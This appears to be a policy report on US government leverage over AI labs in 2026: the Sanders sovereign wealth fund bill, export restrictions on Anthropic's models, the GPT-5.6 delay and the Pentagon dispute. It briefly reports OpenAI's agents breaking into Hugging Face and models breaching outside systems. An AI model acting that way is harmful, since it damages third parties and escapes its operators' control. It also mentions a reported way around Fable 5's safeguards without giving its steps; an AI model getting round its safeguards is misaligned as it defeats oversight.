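Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. Its official summary describes a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in stock. The full text differs from the summary on some important points.

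A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. The last category covers anyone who develops, distributes or sells a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The tax would therefore apply to chipmakers such as Nvidia and the owners of large data centres as well as the frontier labs.

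Companies would have to pay with newly issued shares. If a company had 100 shares, it would create another 100 and hand them to the Treasury, which would then own half. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The new shares would be divided among share classes in the same proportions as the existing ones, so founders could not keep control by giving the government only shares with weak voting rights. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that the bill would override the board decisions and shareholder votes that companies usually need before they issue shares.

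The tax would also recur whenever the company issued more shares, including to employees. If the company in the example, which now has 200 shares, wanted to sell a 10% stake to new investors, it would have to issue 25 shares to them and 25 to the Treasury, for a total of 250. The original private owners' stake would fall from 50% to 40%, while the government's would stay at 50%. AI labs raise large sums by selling stock and pay many of their employees partly in stock, so this rule could cost private owners much more over time than "one-time" suggests.

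A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote all its shares. The president would appoint the members from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

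The commission could block shareholder proposals, but its influence on safety judgements would depend more on the board, to which it would have to elect as many of its own representatives as its shares allowed. They would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits, and nobody could sue them for doing so. A director who thought a profitable model was too dangerous could therefore vote against releasing it. But the same director might also oppose a safe model because it would eliminate jobs. Sanders intends the commission to have that power, and told reporters that its members could work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

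The bill would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies and would require it to publish its voting record at least quarterly.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, for direct payments and for needs such as health care, education and housing. The payment isn't guaranteed, because Congress would still have to pass a law to spend the money and could choose to fund services instead of sending cheques.

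Sanders said the fund's payments would come from shareholder dividends, but admitted that many AI companies are not yet profitable. A 5% annual payment on $7 trillion is $350 billion. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders about $700 billion in dividends a year for the fund to collect that much.

Selling shares would also raise cash, but readers of the bill disagree about whether the fund could sell them. Roll Call reports that it could not. An essay on the website of the LPE Project, which supports a tax paid in stock, suggests selling some regularly. The bill provides only that no payment shall "require" a sale, which seems to let the commission choose to sell.

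AI companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. Alphabet, for example, would presumably have to separate from Google DeepMind. The separated AI company also could not be "held by" any entity in another kind of business. Read strictly, this might force Microsoft to give up its shares in OpenAI, though regulators could decide that the rule covers only controlling owners.

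The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Roll Call gave it little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won control in the November elections, according to CBS News, but the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

### Anthropic's tax-funded payments

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments might need to provide long-term income support, including a universal basic income, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. They could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Reuters described a related Anthropic idea, payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector, as a "digital dividend".

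Anthropic has not ruled out public ownership. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company expects that if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, governments would need new tax revenue and new ways of sharing it, which might include basic income, "sovereign wealth models" and equity-sharing. It says it is less certain about the right answers here than in a milder scenario, where its priority would be expanded unemployment insurance.

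Sanders's summary cites an earlier Anthropic paper as support for national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. That paper collects proposals from several outside experts, including the tax specialist David Gamage, so the quotation may describe an option the company listed rather than a policy it endorsed. Even if Anthropic endorsed such funds, a fund that buys modest stakes would be very different from a bill that takes half of the company and half of its votes.

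A tax has practical advantages over a stake if the purpose is only to share money. The government would receive no votes, board seats or inside information, and it would not have to wait for dividends. It could collect a tax on sales from an unprofitable company, and a tax on capital gains from investors when they sold their shares. The AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston responded to OpenAI's offer by writing "JUST. TAX. THEM." on social media. But Anthropic has not proposed a rate, and the larger payments in its plan depend on a level of unemployment that may never occur. People who want the public to benefit sooner, or to have a vote on what the companies do, would get little from the plan.

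### The president's statements and the Nvidia idea

Trump began promoting public stakes in AI companies in June 2026. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become a partner. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the public would become very rich and that giving something back would make AI "very popular". He promised to gather 12 or 15 leading executives to discuss the idea. Semafor reported that the meeting had not taken place when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models that month, and that the restrictions would probably make it more tense.

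In an interview that TIME published on October 1, Trump said he would not nationalise the frontier labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Stan notes that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company. Trump's two answers are consistent, but he did not say how much control he would want in return.

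On November 23 Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about accusations of insider trading, CBS News reports. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", in remarks quoted by Mint. On December 1 Semafor reported that senior White House officials thought the idea should be taken seriously. According to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, Trump had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia, and the government has no grants to the company that it could convert into shares, as it did with Intel.

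Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) presents Bessent as opposing the plan because Nvidia does not need government aid. The article gives no date or quotation for his objection, which closely matches something he said more than a year earlier. In August 2025, Bessent told Fox Business that Nvidia didn't need financial support and that a stake was not on the table "right now", according to Reuters' *US not eyeing stake in Nvidia, Treasury Secretary Bessent says* (2025). He was open to stakes in other industries, such as shipbuilding, according to Fox Business' *Bessent says Trump exploring stakes in 'other industries' after Intel deal*. It is unclear whether he still opposed a stake in Nvidia in December 2026. He is very unlikely to have objected to all public holdings in successful AI companies, since he had considered using their shares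 to fund Trump Accounts.

Newly unsealed papers from the lawsuit over the government's stake in Intel suggest that Nvidia might find a formal request for shares hard to refuse. Primack (2026) reports in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that materials prepared for Intel's board describe a Commerce Department lawyer telling the company's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The materials also record advice that "rejection will have consequences". They give only one side's account, and the full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed, but they make it harder to treat a company's agreement to give up shares as proof that it acted voluntarily. Nvidia is much stronger financially than Intel was, though it depends on the government for permission to sell advanced chips abroad.

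### Stated and suspected motives

OpenAI, Trump and Sanders all say they want the public to share in the profits from AI. Sanders argues that the public is entitled to a share because companies trained their models on books, art, conversations and other work by millions of people, without permission or payment. His bill therefore treats AI as a public resource, like Alaska's oil. DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds on resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares in private companies. The training argument supports some form of compensation, but it doesn't justify setting the amount at half of a company, or requiring makers of chips or robots to give up shares on the same terms as companies that train models.

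Critics suspect OpenAI wants political favour. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to please the administration, and other investors thought it was a publicity stunt. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, took the talks as evidence that AI companies feared scrutiny and regulation. The timing gives them some support. News of the offer came a week after OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Reuters that a government stake could reassure investors worried about American regulation, although other countries might demand similar stakes in return for access to their markets. But Altman had pitched the idea more than a year before the GPT-5.6 delay, so it can't have been his original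 reason.

A government stake in a lab could also strengthen the case for a federal bailout if the lab were about to fail, NOTUS notes, because officials would have an investment to protect. There is no public evidence that OpenAI made its offer for this reason. Sanders's bill would bar the fund from using its own money to rescue AI companies or prevent their failure, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget.

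Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. He told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Bannon also wants the government to take half of the companies' equity, but he would distribute it to citizens. That could make people richer without giving them as much power as a commission holding half the votes, which could stop a merger at a single meeting. Millions of small shareholders would first have to organise.

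## How regulation and other official powers become leverage

A rule or an official power gives the most leverage over an AI company under four conditions:

- officials can grant or withhold something valuable;
- the standard for their decision is vague;
- delay is costly for the company; and
- appeal is slow.

A vague standard lets an official refuse approval for an unrelated reason, because the company can't prove that it met the requirements. If delay hurts the company, the official can put pressure on it just by taking longer to decide. If appeals are slow, the company will have suffered most of the loss before a judge corrects the decision.

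Suppose a model earns a lab $20 million a day. An official blocks it and offers to lift the block in return for a concession that would cost the lab $100 million. The lab's lawyers think it has a 90% chance of winning in court, but a ruling would take 180 days. Going to court would cost the lab $3.6 billion in lost sales, with a 10% chance of having to make the concession anyway. The lab will probably give in, even though the official is probably breaking the law. If a judge could rule in three days, going to court would cost $60 million in lost sales plus an average of $10 million for the risk of losing, so the lab would do better to refuse.

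The official powers that matter most to AI companies are less precise than a specific duty with a fixed fine, so they give officials more to bargain with.

| Power | What officials control | Standard | Cost of delay | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Access to foreign buyers | National security, broadly defined | Lost sales and unsold stock | Few legal grounds |
| New export controls on a model | Foreign access to the model | National security, broadly defined | Up to all the model's revenue | Few legal grounds |
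| Voluntary pre-release review | Official goodwill and a say over early customers | Classified | A shorter lead over competitors | No formal decision to appeal |
| Procurement | Government contracts | The agency's needs | Small for most large labs | Courts, often after months |
| Investigations | Whether to open, widen or close a case | Broad consumer protection law | Executives' time and investors' confidence | Possible against a demand for documents, hard against the investigation itself |
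| Export promotion | Advocacy, finance and faster licence reviews | The national interest | Competitors reach customers first | Very limited, since nobody is entitled to the help |

Courts can grant temporary relief much faster than they issue final rulings. According to the chronology by Harris and Cho, a judge temporarily blocked one version of Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk 17 days after the company sued, but took more than five months to reach a final ruling. A company that can get temporary relief has much less to fear from a slow final ruling.

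An investigation can put pressure on a company before anyone has found wrongdoing. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency had good reason to ask, because both companies' models had broken into outside systems. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House task force on AI, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports. A company under investigation might therefore hesitate to oppose the White House on other issues, even if Ferguson keeps his two roles separate.

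### The June executive order

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to voluntary testing by CAISI, The Next Web reported.

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The period ends when the partners get the model, so the public could wait longer, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release.

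The order states that its section on model releases does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, the lab could complain but couldn't sue them for violating the order.

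### The restriction on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for all customers. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

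Export officials call this kind of document an "is informed" letter, and use it to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for something that previously required none. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global reported that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review.

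The department cited a law on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreign persons worldwide. It adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the same bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

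Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a similar doubt, because people who send Fable questions never receive its source code or weights, the numbers that make up the model. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible but doubts that it covers remote use.

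Officials gave safety reasons. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said the administration had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risks itself.

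Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it had tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, including some from competitors, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result is right, the restriction did little to keep this ability from attackers. Officials may still have worried that a technique that got past the safeguards once would lead to something worse.

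The restriction ended in stages. On June 18 members of Congress wrote to the department, asking it to explain what they called a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). On June 23 a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted organisations named in an annex, but only for Mythos 5. The annex effectively let the department decide who could use the model, as part of what Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls an "ad hoc regulatory regime". The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

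By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company had also committed to giving officials early access to important models and their safeguards, promptly reporting serious weaknesses to them, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

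The filter dealt with the problem officials had raised. It's less clear why the release of Fable 5 should have depended on computing power for government research, if it did. Anthropic said some of the commitments reflected existing work, and it may have offered the rest willingly. But it made the commitments after the government had shown that it could take the company's newest products off the market in an evening, and the company could not have expected a final court ruling for months. Congress had also exempted decisions under the export control law from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company can mainly argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

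The letter to Anthropic also changed the consequences other labs might face for refusing a review. Trump's June order contains no penalty for a lab that declines one. But when Representative Ami Bera asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order.

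### The delay of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, OpenAI announced that only a small group of partners could use GPT-5.6 at first. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked for the limit so that the government could test the model's security before a wider release (Quartz, 2026). The first group had 20 partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback on them.

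OpenAI's tests had put the model below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. The model had found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, but had not turned them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

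OpenAI nevertheless objected to the government's role, writing that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It said it had agreed because it saw the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This explanation concerns the model's release rather than its dangers, and suggests that OpenAI expected a refusal to cause a longer delay, although it doesn't show that any official threatened a delay.

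CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given its approval, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models. The official is probably right about the law, but if the government made no decision, OpenAI had nothing to appeal, and officials had no duty to explain why some customers could use the model two weeks before others.

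Officials described Anthropic's case differently. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic did need a licence, so "approve" had a legal meaning there. Constantin relays unnamed sources who said that by mid-July the White House was also deciding who could join OpenAI's early-access programme, Daybreak, through a government programme called Gold Eagle.

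### Payment for export licences

The government had already traded export permission for money in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for chips it could no longer sell. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

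It's hard to explain these payments as a security measure, because Nvidia paying 15% of a chip's price to the US Treasury doesn't change what a Chinese military laboratory could do with the chip. Supporters can answer that the government had decided the risk was tolerable, and that taxpayers deserved something for a valuable permission. But the export control law forbids the department to charge fees for considering licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A company that thought the payment was unlawful could have sued, but would have lost sales during the case.

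The revenue shares are clearer evidence of leverage than anything that happened in June, because the government openly asked for something that would not reduce the risk. They also gave the government a financial interest in chip sales even though it owned no stock.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

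- monitor the models' abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord gives officials less direct influence over a release than the June arrangements did. The auditor works independently of the government, and a company's directors receive the auditor's reports. A lab could follow every step and still release a model that the White House disliked.

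The weakness of the self-policing accord is that nobody has specified what happens to a company that breaks it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise and that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement. The signers also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until then, an official who believes that a company has broken its promise can ignore the matter, criticise the company publicly, or use an unrelated power against it, and the company has no agreed way to show that it kept its word.

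### The national champions plan

Officials can gain leverage from benefits as well as penalties. In November 2026 the administration planned to name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be named AI national champions, WSJ reports* (Stan, 2026). The administration aimed to help them win foreign customers from Chinese competitors by selling American chips, models and other products together.

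The Commerce Department already had an export programme of this kind, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies must offer a complete package, from chips and data storage to models, security measures and applications. They must also comply with export controls and name the countries they want to sell to. The department had received 78 applications by July 2026. The packages it selects may get diplomatic support, federal financing and faster reviews of export licences.

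Faster reviews are the benefit most likely to give officials leverage, because the same department runs the programme and issues the licences. If a competitor's licences arrive in a month and a company's own take six months, the company may lose the customer even though no one refused it a licence. Officials can also choose freely which companies to favour. Anthropic, for example, was on the reported list while the Pentagon was still removing its products from military systems. Government help with exports can be good policy, especially if Chinese companies receive similar help, and a company that never received it would be no worse off in absolute terms. But once a company has built its foreign business around the programme, threatening to remove it is much like threatening it with a penalty.

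### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

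California's suit may eventually cost OpenAI more than the two-week delay of GPT-5.6 did, but it gives officials less freedom. The state has to set out its accusations in a public complaint and prove them in court. OpenAI can see the evidence, call its own witnesses and appeal. Unless a judge grants an earlier order, the company can keep selling its models during the case, so delay does not automatically hurt it. Delay is a much bigger problem for a company that is penalized before a court rules, as Anthropic was in June.

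A lawsuit can still give the state leverage. The attorney general chooses which company to sue, and the company may settle even a weak case to avoid years of bad publicity. The settlement could include promises that no court would have ordered. But OpenAI can refuse to settle and make the state prove its case, whereas Anthropic had to shut down its models before it could contest the evidence against them.

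### Whether heavier regulation means more leverage

Opponents of licensing can use the events of June as a warning about what a stronger law would do. Their argument has five premises:

1. A law that could stop dangerous models would have to let officials block or delay a release.
2. Nobody can define every danger in advance, so the law would have to leave a good deal to officials' judgement.
3. Labs lose so much from delay that they would concede a lot to avoid it.
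4. Judges are slow, and reluctant to overrule the government on national security.
5. Officials have aims other than safety, and some of them would use the power to pursue those aims.

It would follow that a heavier law gives officials more leverage, including over decisions that the law doesn't mention.

The revenue shares support the claim that officials will use security powers for other purposes, and the 18 days without Fable 5 show how quickly a lab can lose access to its market. But the argument assumes a law that lets officials stop a release. Duties to publish test results, report incidents or hire auditors can be demanding without giving anyone that power. The argument fits better with proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July by a Democratic and a Republican congressman that would give the government the power to shut down AI models (DW, *US floats AI 'kill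 switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026).

Standards can be made more specific, even if some vagueness is unavoidable. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could have published a control that applied to every developer once it had identified the technical features that worried it. Anthropic has proposed scoring ways around a model's safeguards by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and find. Such scores would still require judgement, but a company could compare its own with a competitor's and challenge unequal treatment.

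Supporters of regulation can also point out that the government restricted two labs in June without any licensing law, just after the president had disclaimed mandatory licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune the result was a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, called it an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. A licensing statute could set a public threshold and a deadline, require written reasons, and provide a quick appeal. Labs would have more legal duties than in June, but officials would have fewer ways to demand something else in return for permission.

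The voluntary framework that followed the June order offers few of these protections. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, what thresholds applied or which partners would get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers and labs might train their models to pass it, but this doesn't explain why the procedure or the time limits should be secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the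 framework to write its own rules.

Voluntary arrangements have an advantage over laws when the technology changes faster than Congress can act, and a lab can try to negotiate terms that suit its model. If companies can refuse without consequences, these arrangements also leave them freer than a law would, but a lab could hardly assume that refusal was safe after Kessler's warning.

A clear statute would reduce leverage only if it also limited the older powers. If Congress created a careful licensing process but left the Commerce Department free to send "is informed" letters whenever it disliked the outcome, officials would gain a second way to stop a model. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. It would clarify the department's authority and remove much of the legal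 doubt about the June order. But the standard for using that authority would remain as vague as before unless Congress also defined which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

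## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for two purposes. In response, the government tried to cut the company off from all federal agencies and military contractors. The case is the clearest test so far of what a lab risks by refusing its government, because both sides argued in public and two courts then examined the record. The court papers mostly call the department the "Department of War", the administration's other name for it.

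### The contract and the two refusals

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. Harris and Cho note that three other American companies received contracts with the same maximum value. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

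Anthropic's terms for these customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

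Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

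Anthropic's objection to weapons is a safety judgement because it rests on how Claude performs, while its objection to surveillance is partly a view about what the law should forbid. An official could trust Anthropic's engineers on Claude's reliability and still think that Congress, rather than a supplier, should fill gaps in surveillance law.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its officials objected to a supplier having the power to forbid those uses. In January, Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable, but that the department's other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the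 acting attorney general, later argued that operational control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

The department also argued, on practical grounds, that a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no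 objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the department. This uncertainty is a strong reason for the department to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason to stop other customers from buying Claude.

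### February 27

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On February 26, Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

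At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that an aircraft maker that used Claude only to answer questions from airlines would have had to choose between Claude and its military business.

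Some agencies began cutting ties that same day, before the Pentagon made its formal case. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two statutes

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

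| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What officials may do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a supplier from covered technology purchases |
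| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

According to Lawfare, Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. Before excluding a supplier, the defense secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives the department considered. The law gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business.

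Hegseth made similar findings under Section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and also found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from department systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

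### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*), which her injunction left it free to do. Michael called the ruling "a disgrace". The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal.

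Lin's final judgment of August 27 held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The main evidence was what officials had written. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had become an unacceptable risk partly because it behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth and Trump had publicly attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology the day after Amodei's statement. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years, but nobody in the department had recorded them as a security risk before the dispute became public.

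The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. Lin was not persuaded, in part because the government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what contract it signed. If so, accepting the department's terms on February 27 would not have removed the supposed risk.

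Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before they acted. She thought a response could have mattered, because Michael had misunderstood the technology. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new model before using it. Michael repeated the warning in court, but dropped it from a second declaration he filed a week later. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

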